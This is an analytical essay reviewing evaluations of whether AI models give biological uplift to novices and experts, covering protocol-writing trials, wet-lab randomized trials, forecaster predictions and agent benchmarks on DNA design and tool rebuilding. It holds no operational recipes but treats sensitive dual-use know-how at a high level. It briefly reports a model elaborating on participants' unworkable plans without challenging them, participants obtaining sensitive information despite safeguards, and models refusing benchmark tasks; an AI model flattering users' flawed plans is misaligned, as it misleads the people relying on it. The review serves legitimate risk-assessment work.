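Anthropic set a harder task for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for producing a difficult virus already described in print. The rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", each covering a mistake that would guarantee failure.

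| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six people who had only the internet. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable.

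Counting fatal mistakes improves on the 2025 ratio because the count has no artificial ceiling and good marks elsewhere cannot hide a fatal flaw. *RSP Evaluations*, a third-party reading of the system card, reports average marks of 27% for the control group and 68% for the agent. Each of the agent's protocols still had at least three mistakes that would guarantee failure, so a mark of 68% does not mean that a protocol would probably work.

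Even the average number of failures is a poor guide to the chance of success, because a modest change in the average can come with a large relative change in that chance. Suppose that all 18 gates are equally hard and that passing one has no effect on passing another. An average of 6.6 failures then means that about 3 protocols in 10,000 pass every gate, and an average of 4.3 means that about 7 in 1,000 do. The average falls by a third, while the share of protocols without a fatal mistake rises 27-fold but stays below 1%. At an average of 1.8, the share would be 15%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates for Mythos Preview.

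The groups are too small for fine comparisons between models. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical mistakes than people with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or because they had three days instead of four to fit in their 16 hours.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write detailed plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Because all ten had the model, graders had to judge how much it had contributed. They found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea instead of challenging it. Experts, by contrast, consistently produced largely feasible scenarios. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that advice is less useful to people who cannot judge it, although the participants who struggled in this trial had PhDs in biology.

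### Odds and chances in the UK institute's trial

The UK's AISI compared protocols for recovering a virus written by non-experts who used leading models with those written by a group that had only the internet. The non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Even the low end of that interval would be a substantial benefit, so this is stronger evidence than the 2024 trials.

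Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely". That describes a ratio of probabilities, but AISI had published an odds ratio. The conversions below show how much the difference matters.

| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI, at 4.7 times the odds | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|
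| 1% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The figure of 4.7 describes what non-experts wrote, although Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested this ability in a wet lab. AISI's laboratory work tested selected AI-written protocols to check its marking.

The result also depends on what counts as feasible. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes how the institute marks protocols written by models alone. An AI marker works through a rubric from the lowest score to the highest and stops at the first requirement that the protocol fails to meet. It marks each protocol ten times and reports the median score. In one harmless test on genetically modifying petunias, human experts rechecked a small sample of the protocols that the AI marker had passed and lowered the scores of more than 70% of those in the sample.

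The experts and the AI marker disagreed mostly about whether a protocol had to name one particular component. The rubric required it, and the experts followed the rubric more strictly than the marker did. Pencharz and colleagues were unsure whether the requirement made much difference to success, so the stricter marks were not necessarily more accurate. The marker can also fail a sound protocol that uses a method missing from the rubric. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, likewise concluded that their own AI marker needed more rigorous checking.

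Lenient marking distorts the comparison most when it favours one group. Suppose that 10% of people with the internet and 34% of people with AI write protocols that pass, and that a stricter marker would reject 70% of the passes in both groups. The rates fall to 3% and about 10%, but the AI group still passes 3.4 times as often. If the lenient marker was mainly impressed by fluent, detailed AI prose, though, the stricter one might reject 70% of the AI group's passes and none of the others. Both groups would then pass about 10% of the time, and AI would show no benefit. Hiding the writers' identities from markers only partly solves this, because AI prose is often easy to recognise.

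### Eight sets of tests

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in February 2026, is much broader than the other trials. Ten people, mostly with arts or social science backgrounds, answered written biology questions over two months, using AI for some tasks and the internet alone for others. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks, usually one each. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task. People in the AI condition could use several leading models from 2025 and compare their answers.

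Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The arithmetic shows why the headline figure of 4.16 reads as an odds ratio:

- Ratio of accuracies: 17 / 5 = 3.4
- Odds without AI: 5 / 95 = 0.053
- Odds with AI: 17 / 83 = 0.205
- Odds ratio: 0.205 / 0.053 = 3.9

The figure of 4.16 is consistent with an odds ratio. Accuracies of 5% without AI and 17% with it give an odds ratio of 3.9, and rounding can explain the difference. Accuracies of 4.8% and 17.4%, for example, give 4.2. If 4.16 were instead a ratio of accuracies, a control group at 5% would imply about 21% with AI. Read as odds ratios, the published interval of 2.63 to 6.87 corresponds to an accuracy with AI of between 12% and 27% when the control group is at 5%.

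The average also combines very different results.

| Test | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long-form virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

The gain was largest as a ratio on the virology test and in points on one coding task. On another coding task, both groups scored zero.

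The ratio is high largely because the virology test uses all-or-nothing marking. On questions with seven statements, for example, raising the share of correct individual judgements from 65% to 83% would lift the score from 5% to 27%. People with AI also did better on a measure that gives partial credit, so the benefit is real, though its size depends on the marking.

The long-form virology task is the exception, and the one closest to planning a whole piece of work. The researchers gave both groups the main scientific paper on the subject, and they suspect this removed AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the right source. Scale AI, which co-led the study, gives the same explanation. If they are right, much of AI's value in the other tests may have come from finding information. But only about 15 people attempted the task, and the instructions accidentally left out a required part.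 An online commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, argues that the data do not adequately support the study's headline. That goes too far, since people with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, though the headline alone would not lead a reader to expect an exception.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert results. They scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with the experts' 22.2%, but only 25.3% on the molecular biology test, compared with the experts' 32.5%. The comparison favors the novices because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions, while the experts had 15 to 30.

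The abstract also states that 89.6% of participants "reported little difficulty" getting sensitive information despite safeguards. In the body of the paper, this is the share whose written comments did not indicate any difficulty. Some of them may have had difficulty without mentioning it.

### What a marked plan proves

A good score shows that a person with a model can produce a document that a grader considers sound, but the person may not understand it. Someone who pastes the task into a chatbot and hands in the reply gets the same score as someone who could justify every line, though only the second is likely to cope when something goes wrong. Anthropic warned that a significant gap between writing and execution would remain even if a protocol got a perfect score, because the work is difficult for experts too.

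A low score on a written plan doesn't prove that the model is safe either. Pencharz and colleagues point out that written tasks leave out trial and error, which is part of all laboratory science. Someone with a flawed plan might discover the flaw in the lab and ask the model for help, or might never work out why the experiment failed.

An attacker also has no one to mark their answers, so they have to judge for themselves which are right. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people who said they were 100% confident in an answer averaged about 45% with AI and about 35% without it. AI therefore made people less overconfident, but those who used it were still wrong more often than right when they felt certain.

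### Novices who do worse than their own tool

On several tests, the novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answers. AI alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, while novices using AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%.

Some novices seem to have trusted the models too little. About 83% tried to verify what a model told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking is normally a good habit, but a novice who cannot evaluate an expert answer may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

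The average score of a group of novices is therefore a poor upper bound on the risk. A person can score higher by deferring to the model more, and practice may also help. Models also improve during a study. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through the data collection, and only 11% of the participants used it.

People using a model can also score higher than the model does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. A few participants found questions from the test posted online, which may explain some of the gap. But some biologists did better than the agent in the Mythos Preview trial, where the agent's protocols ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of those that biologists wrote with the same model. An evaluator who wants a cautious estimate should test the model both alone and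 with people, and use the higher result.

The best participants also matter more than the average, since an attacker needs only one plan that works. OpenAI therefore counted how many people scored at least eight out of ten. GPT-4 raised that number on almost every task, but again the increases were not statistically significant. Small trials are especially likely to miss rare successes. If one biologist in 50 could write a flawless protocol with Mythos Preview, a trial with 12 biologists would have a 78% chance of including no such biologist.

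## Trials in which beginners do the laboratory work

A grader can judge a plan only on paper. Very few researchers have tested whether people can carry one out, which requires giving them a laboratory, a harmless task and enough time, then counting how many finish with AI and how many finish without it.

In an early pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees with no wet-lab experience. Each had to get ordinary laboratory bacteria to produce a harmless protein. The work took about three days, and anyone who failed could try again. Five people could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model.

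| | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The apparent threefold gain in the first row is weak evidence that AI helped. Four of the ten people finished at the first attempt. If AI made no difference, chance would put at least three of those four in the AI group 26% of the time. For the confirmed results in the last row, chance would give the AI group a lead 50% of the time.

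Experts also helped people in both groups who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word a prompt, so some of the participants' success was due to human help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the results were consistent with uplift, but that too many people in the control group could do the task for a study to measure uplift well.

In early sessions, researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with video and voice. It often told the volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. They found the voice distracting and went back to text. The o1 model made fewer mistakes of this kind, but its replies were so long that reading them slowed people down. Someone grading such a reply against a rubric might well give it full marks.

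Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should describe how people use AI rather than aim for statistical power, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. That is good advice for a study of ten people, but anyone who has to judge how dangerous a model is also needs to know how much it helps, and only a larger trial can measure that.

### Eight weeks with no teacher

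The research nonprofit Active Site summarises its trial, the largest public one so far, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and Hong and colleagues give the full account. The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

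Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but nobody taught them any biology. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a one-line goal for each task. They had to work out for themselves how to reach the goal and which items to request from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

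The five tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues chose low-risk, unrelated materials for each task so the finished pieces could not be combined into anything dangerous. The virus participants made cannot reproduce by itself. Scientists tested the samples without knowing who had used AI.

The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production.

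| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

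People with AI did slightly worse on the main measure but better on four of the five tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant.

The main measure only partly tests end-to-end execution. Participants did not use the product of one task in the next, because the researchers supplied fresh materials for each. They also did not have to obtain anything or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than the real ones. These conditions made the trial easier than an attacker's project, but others made it harder. Participants had a deadline, whereas an attacker could spend a year on the work. They also could not study at home, and they could read online forums but not post questions on them.

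Supplying the materials helped both groups, so its effect on the comparison between them is unclear. If AI is good at helping people plan and equip a laboratory, the trial didn't measure some of its benefit. If a lack of equipment would stop most people with or without AI, even fewer would have succeeded in a more realistic trial, and the absolute gain from AI would have been smaller.

### Four successes and five

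The percentages on the main measure come from four people who finished with AI and five who finished without it. If one more person had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the AI group would have been ahead, 6.5% to 5.3%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates. Based on pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference with about 75 people in each group. They expected 53% of the control group to succeed at cell culture, which was almost exactly right. But they also expected 58.5% of that group to succeed at cloning and 42% at virus production, and only 18% and 12% did.

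With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed the effect if AI had almost doubled the completion rate. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2), and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3).

The interval for the absolute gain runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. If the model had let an extra 20 beginners in every 100 do this work in eight weeks, the trial would almost certainly have had a different result. But it might easily have had this result even if the model had helped an extra three in every 100, which is a lot of people if many try.

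The same few people tended to succeed at both virus production and cloning. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so anyone who succeeded at both virus production and cloning had completed all three tasks. If success at those two tasks had been independent, about two people in each group would have completed all three. Instead, four people did in one group and five in the other. This matters for estimating uplift because AI might raise the average participant's chance at every task without increasing the small number of people who can do them all.

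Ability made a clear difference in one task, cell culture. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at it. Access to AI came with about 1.8 times the odds. The participants averaged 115 on the reasoning test, compared with a general average of 100, so they were not typical beginners.

### Further along, but seldom finished

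Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they registered in advance. But it is probably still the best single summary, because it uses every success instead of only nine.

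The researchers also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them and behind only at the completion of cloning. (Active Site's summary gives 16 of 17.) Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps even if AI gives no further help. A lead at 21 of 22 steps is therefore more likely to happen by chance than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, which would almost never happen.

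In an analysis that allows for this, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The researchers had registered one halfway milestone per task before the trial began, and the AI group did better on three of the four. On the fourth, for virus production, about 13% of each group reached the milestone.

The evidence for a real benefit is strongest in cell culture. Half the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, and half the control group by about day 45. People with AI also needed fewer attempts. Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, a difference that passes the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.025). However, the researchers tested five tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they tested only for an improvement, which makes the threshold easier to pass. The cell culture result would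 not count as significant under the stricter rule OpenAI used in 2024.

If AI mainly makes beginners faster, the measured uplift depends on the length of the trial. On a task that most people eventually manage, a gap between the groups at eight weeks would shrink by week sixteen as the control group caught up. The gap might only begin to open at week sixteen if hardly anyone has had time to finish the task. Jia and colleagues' estimates of learning times also suggest that few beginners would finish in 156 hours.

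The cell culture result is also some evidence against the view that the need for tacit knowledge stops beginners. People normally learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells in person from a teacher, but more than half of the control group learned enough of both in eight weeks without a teacher or AI.

### Why YouTube came first

In the exit survey, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This is probably because a video shows how to hold and move things, while a beginner who reads that a motion should be gentle may not know what that looks like. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach this kind of skill better than a written exchange.

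However, the ranking partly reflects how the survey counted votes. YouTube was a single option, while people with AI could divide their votes among three companies' models. They used AI more than they used any one website. So the survey shows that video was valuable, but not that AI as a whole was less valuable.

Access to YouTube also made the control group stronger. Both groups could use it, so whatever they learned from it could not appear as uplift. A trial that compared AI with a textbook might have found a much larger gain with the same models.

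Between the second week and the end of the eight-week trial, participants who had AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably not just blaming the AI for how hard the work was.

Some of the beginners may not have used the models well. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). About 40% never uploaded an image, though Hong and colleagues could count uploads only for the OpenAI and Google models, so the true share may be lower. In an article for the evaluation group METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes that beginners may learn to use AI better, and that other developers may build tools that make a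 model easier to use. If either happens, the trial will have underestimated what the same model could do later.

It is unclear whether heavier AI use helped. People who used AI more were somewhat more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39 per standard deviation of use), but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success, though the interval is wide enough that a strong link is still possible.

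### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report what 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted before the results were in.

| Median forecast for all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
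| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The forecasters as a whole expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%. That gain of 15 percentage points is well above the upper limit of the trial's interval, 6.9 points. But the risk ratio they expected, about 2.25, is below the upper limit of its interval, 2.62. The trial therefore contradicts the absolute gain they expected but not the relative one. Much of their error came from underestimating how hard the work is for beginners.

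The virologists made that mistake most. People who have done a task for years may forget how many small things they once had to learn, so there is reason to be cautious about expert estimates of how fast beginners learn, including those of Jia and colleagues. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise success by only a third, which is close to Hong and colleagues' estimate from combining the tasks. Neither comparison is very reliable, because there were only 17 virologists.

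After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters took a second survey, and their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 kept it the same. The change is small for a result that surprised most of them, but it is reasonable if they thought beginners accounted for little of the risk or newer models would soon do better.

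The forecasters did not expect much better results from later trials, though. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% for a repeat in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that models have often improved on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected. The forecasters had corrected for being too optimistic about 2025, and they may have corrected too far if the 2025 models failed for reasons that developers could quickly fix.

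### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND published evidence that some of the reasons were of that kind. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task, the only task in which fewer people succeeded with AI than without.

Before starting the laboratory work, participants had to make a design choice that needs only a computer, and then choose a suitable method. A model ought to be most useful for these steps, and according to the original analysis it was. Of the 60 people with AI who began the task, 56 requested the right materials. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) then succeeded, so it looked as if most people had good instructions but could not carry them out.

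But many of the 56 had requested the right materials along with others. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what each person used in their last attempt.

| People with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 |
| Began the cloning task | 60 |
| Made the right design choice | 33 |
| Also chose the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Almost half of those who began had a design that could not succeed, however skilfully they worked. Of the 29 who had a workable design and method, 12 (41%) succeeded. The transcripts show that models often gave incorrect advice. Some of the failures that people had attributed to poor laboratory skills were due to this written advice.

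The 41% figure is probably too high for beginners in general, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it as an upper bound. People who noticed that a model's advice was wrong, or who asked better questions, were more likely to be among the 29, and they may also be more careful in the laboratory. Nobody knows how many of the other 31 would have succeeded with a correct design.

The table uses three assumptions about those 31 to give an idea of what correct advice might have achieved. The last column compares the AI group's success rate with the control group's actual rate of 18%.

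| If the other 31 had had a correct design and method | Success in the AI group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None of them would have succeeded | 16% | 0.85 |
| They would have succeeded half as often as the 29 | 24% | 1.3 |
| They would have succeeded as often as the 29 | 32% | 1.75 |

If the second assumption is about right, good advice would have turned a small loss into a modest gain. The gain on the main measure would have been limited in any case, because only 14 people in the AI group succeeded at virus production. Even if all 14 had also completed the cloning task, the group's overall success rate would have been 18%. That rate might have been higher if spending less time on bad designs had given people more time for the other tasks.

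Counting only the last attempt could also misclassify people. Someone with the right design might spoil the work through poor technique, blame the design and switch to a wrong one. The failure would then count as a bad design, although it began with poor technique. Conversely, someone who found the right design only in the final week had one chance to carry it out. Their failure would count as poor technique, but it would be weak evidence of what they could have learned with practice.

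The counts also cover only the people with AI. Fourteen people in the control group succeeded at the same task, so at least that many found a workable design without a model. Researchers need the same counts from the control group's notebooks to learn whether AI made the choice of design better or worse. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group first requested materials sooner and that the two groups requested the right ones at similar rates, but the comparison of rates used the looser definition that Rodriguez and colleagues showed to be misleading. If the control group chose wrong designs just as often, bad advice explains why AI gave no advantage on this task, but not why the AI group finished slightly behind, though a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

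SecureBio has taken a side in this debate. Its essay by Jia and colleagues, which appeared nine days before the new analysis, argues against relying on inexperience as a safeguard. Nelly Mak worked on both. However, anyone with the notebooks could check the counts, and they fit what Hong and colleagues had reported about errors in the models' answers on this task.

The new analysis changes what the trial implies about written tests. The participants could use o3, which had outscored 94% of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but they often did not get good written answers on a decision that could ruin the whole task. They asked in their own words, not a virologist's, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed badly on poor prompts. The trial therefore does not show that good written answers are of little use in a laboratory. A written test built from questions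 that beginners actually ask might have predicted the result much better.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and are less affected by poor prompts. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is plausible because a known obstacle has become smaller. But they tested the newer models on written answers, which does not show how many beginners would act on the better advice, or how many of them would then fail for some other reason. No comparable public trial with 2026 models appears to exist yet.

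### An encouraging report without numbers

The UK's AISI is more positive. Its trends report states that, in internal studies, "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have an AI model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The claim deserves some weight because AISI has run its own laboratory work.

But AISI doesn't report success rates, the number of participants or results from a control group. Beginners with only the internet can also succeed at hard tasks, as five of the 76 in the American trial did. Without a control group for comparison, AISI's claim is evidence that beginners can succeed with AI, but not that they succeeded because of it.

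The link between use and success has the same weakness. More determined people probably ask the model more questions and also work harder at the bench, and people who are making progress have more to ask about. Heavy users could therefore do better even if the model were useless. To separate these explanations, AISI would have to randomly assign people to more or less use, or to more or less training in using AI. AISI says it hopes to publish more of this research, and the numbers could make the evidence much stronger.

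### Beginners or people with some training

Another objection to all of these trials is that they study the wrong people. A student with a year in a laboratory, or a biologist working outside their specialty, already has the basic skills. They may lack only a particular piece of knowledge, such as a workable design, which a model can supply in writing. They are also more likely than beginners to notice a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question. If so, AI will help them before it helps beginners, and trials of beginners will show the risk late.

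Some historical evidence supports the objection. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the FBI blamed the anthrax letters on a trained scientist. OpenAI's 2024 trial also supports it weakly, because the gain was larger for biologists than for students.

The reply is that beginners greatly outnumber trained biologists. Suppose that 100 beginners attempt a task for every trained biologist who attempts it. If AI raises each beginner's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02% and the biologist's from 1% to 3%, the beginners produce 0.01 extra successes on average and the biologist produces 0.02. If each beginner's chance instead rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the beginners produce 0.1, five times the biologist's figure. AI doubles the beginners' chance in both cases, so which group adds more successes depends on the starting rates, which nobody knows for a real weapon.

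The American trial provides only weak evidence about how training affects the benefit people get from AI. Participants with more biology experience did not gain noticeably more or less from AI, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so the trial compared people with almost no laboratory experience to people with slightly more.

METR's article calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, and Active Site has said that its methods could extend to PhD students. Such trials will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and differ from one another much more than beginners do. If the two best virologists land in the same group by chance, they can distort the results of a small trial. Researchers can get around this by having each person do one task with AI and a similar one without it, then comparing that person's two results. The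 novice study of written biology questions did this with ten people. This is harder to do in a laboratory, because what someone learns in the first task may help in the second.

The tasks would also have to change. Most trained biologists could probably complete the beginners' tasks without AI, which would leave a model little room to help, as happened on a smaller scale at Los Alamos. Experts would have to usually fail a suitable task without AI. The task would also have to be similar enough to the work people fear to be informative, without teaching participants anything that would help them do that work.

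## AI agents that carry out the computer work themselves

An evaluator can let the model do the work itself, as an agent, to get an answer more quickly than from a trial with people. For now this mostly means work on a computer.

In an agent test, the evaluator gives the AI agent a goal instead of a question. The evaluator also provides tools, such as data files and a place to run programs, and limits how much time or money the agent can spend. The agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it submits a product or reaches the limit. Another program usually scores the product.

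Suppose a shop wants a program that turns its sales records into invoices. In a written-answer test, a model describes how the program should work, and a marker judges the description. In an agent test, the agent gets the records and produces the invoices, and an evaluator checks whether they have the right names and totals. A small mistake might lose the written answer one mark, or none if the marker misses it, but in the agent test it could make every invoice wrong. But the agent can also run its program, see that the totals don't add up and fix the mistake. Its finished work can therefore be better or worse than its first written answer would suggest.

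The score also depends on the time and tools the agent is given. An agent that fails in 12 hours might succeed in 24, so a failure shows only that this agent did not finish under those limits. Because no user takes part, an agent test avoids the problem of novices who do worse than the model they are using. But it also doesn't show whether a novice could set the agent to work on the right goal.

### Tasks with and without a published method

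*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as agents on three molecular biology tasks. In one, the agent designs pieces of DNA, in another it writes code for a liquid-handling robot, and the third concerns the screening of DNA orders. Each model attempted each task ten times. Software checked the results against fixed criteria, so the scores did not depend on how convincing a marker found the work.

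For comparison, Liu and colleagues hired biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python programming. They paid the biologists $200 per task, allowed up to five hours for each and checked that they did not use AI. The biologists averaged 33% on the DNA design task, 22% on the screening task and 20% on the robot task. Two models got perfect scores on the robot task, and Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on the DNA design task.

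Liu and colleagues report that every agent beat the median expert on all three tasks, but three of the eight models have no score on the screening task because they refused every attempt at it. Refusals also weaken Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on DNA design, because Liu and colleagues counted only the attempts a model did not refuse, and Opus 4.6 refused more than half of its attempts at that task.

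The experts' low scores also need explaining. The tasks require both biology and programming, and some experts made mistakes in each. They spent 175 hours in total, nearly the full five hours per attempt, so many may have run out of time. Only nine experts did the robot task. An expert with a free week, a colleague who programs and a robot to practise on would presumably do much better. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents do this work faster than experts, but weaker evidence that they are more capable.

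The agents did worst on the task with no published method to follow. Liu and colleagues conclude that models grasp established methods well but are weaker at conceptual leaps. This is plausible and fits the finding that agents on Reilly and colleagues' laboratory tasks interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. However, one task is a small sample of creative work, and some of the strongest models refused this one, so the results don't show how well they would have done.

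Liu and colleagues also tested the robot code on a real machine. A person loaded code written by an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, and passed any error messages back to the model until the code ran. All three experiments produced the intended DNA. The model did better in the laboratory, where the person made sure it saw every error, than in the computer simulation. This was apparently because in the simulation it did not always check its work, although it had the software to do so. An agent working alone may therefore score lower than the same model could with help from someone who understands very little but keeps reporting what went wrong.

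Writing about *ABC-Bench* uses "end to end" in two senses, which could easily mislead a reader. An earlier abstract of *ABC-Bench* describes agent benchmarks as testing whether agents can perform complex tasks "end-to-end", meaning that they finish the task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that agents match experts on some technical steps but do not yet automate the whole pathway end to end. Both statements are right, because the pathway is a project made up of many tasks.

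RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight models as agents on DNA design, and all eight produced biologically coherent designs in at least some attempts. An academic's summary of the study, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), adds that the newest models reliably met every scoring criterion and that a harmless design by an older model worked in a laboratory.

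Agents can also operate other specialised software that someone else has built. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can manage the first steps of using biological software, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes a test in which agents used AI protein design tools effectively but inconsistently.

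### Rebuilding software from a description

Collins found that nobody built a working TEA laser from written sources alone. In *ReproBAIT*, a joint project of AISI and SecureBio, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question in software by measuring how much of a scientific tool an agent can rebuild from a written account. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains the reason for the test. Some developers publish a description of a biological AI tool but keep the code private, to protect their business or to prevent misuse. If an agent can rebuild the tool from the description, keeping the code private protects much less.

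Muthupandiyan and colleagues chose three tools. ProteinMPNN takes the three-dimensional shape of a protein and proposes a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into it. RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three, generates new protein shapes, among other things. The simplest is an unnamed commercial tool that generates small molecules. Its developers have published a paper about it but not its code.

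The agent received either the abstract of the tool's paper or the full paper with its supplements. It also received training data, one graphics processor and 12 hours. It could install standard software packages but otherwise had no internet access. It could design the tool in any way. A separate computer then ran the agent's tool on problems the agent had never seen and compared its score with the original tool's on the same measure. A score of 100% means the two tools did equally well.

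Four models made three attempts at each tool with each kind of document, 72 attempts in all. The table shows their average scores.

| Agent | ProteinMPNN, abstract | ProteinMPNN, paper | Molecule tool, abstract | Molecule tool, paper | RFdiffusion3, abstract | RFdiffusion3, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.0% | 109.5% | 101.6% | 100.7% | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.1% | 90.5% | 100.8% | 99.5% | 101.1% (known structures) | 99.6% (known structures) |
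| Kimi K3 | 87.1% | 92.0% | 100.7% | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
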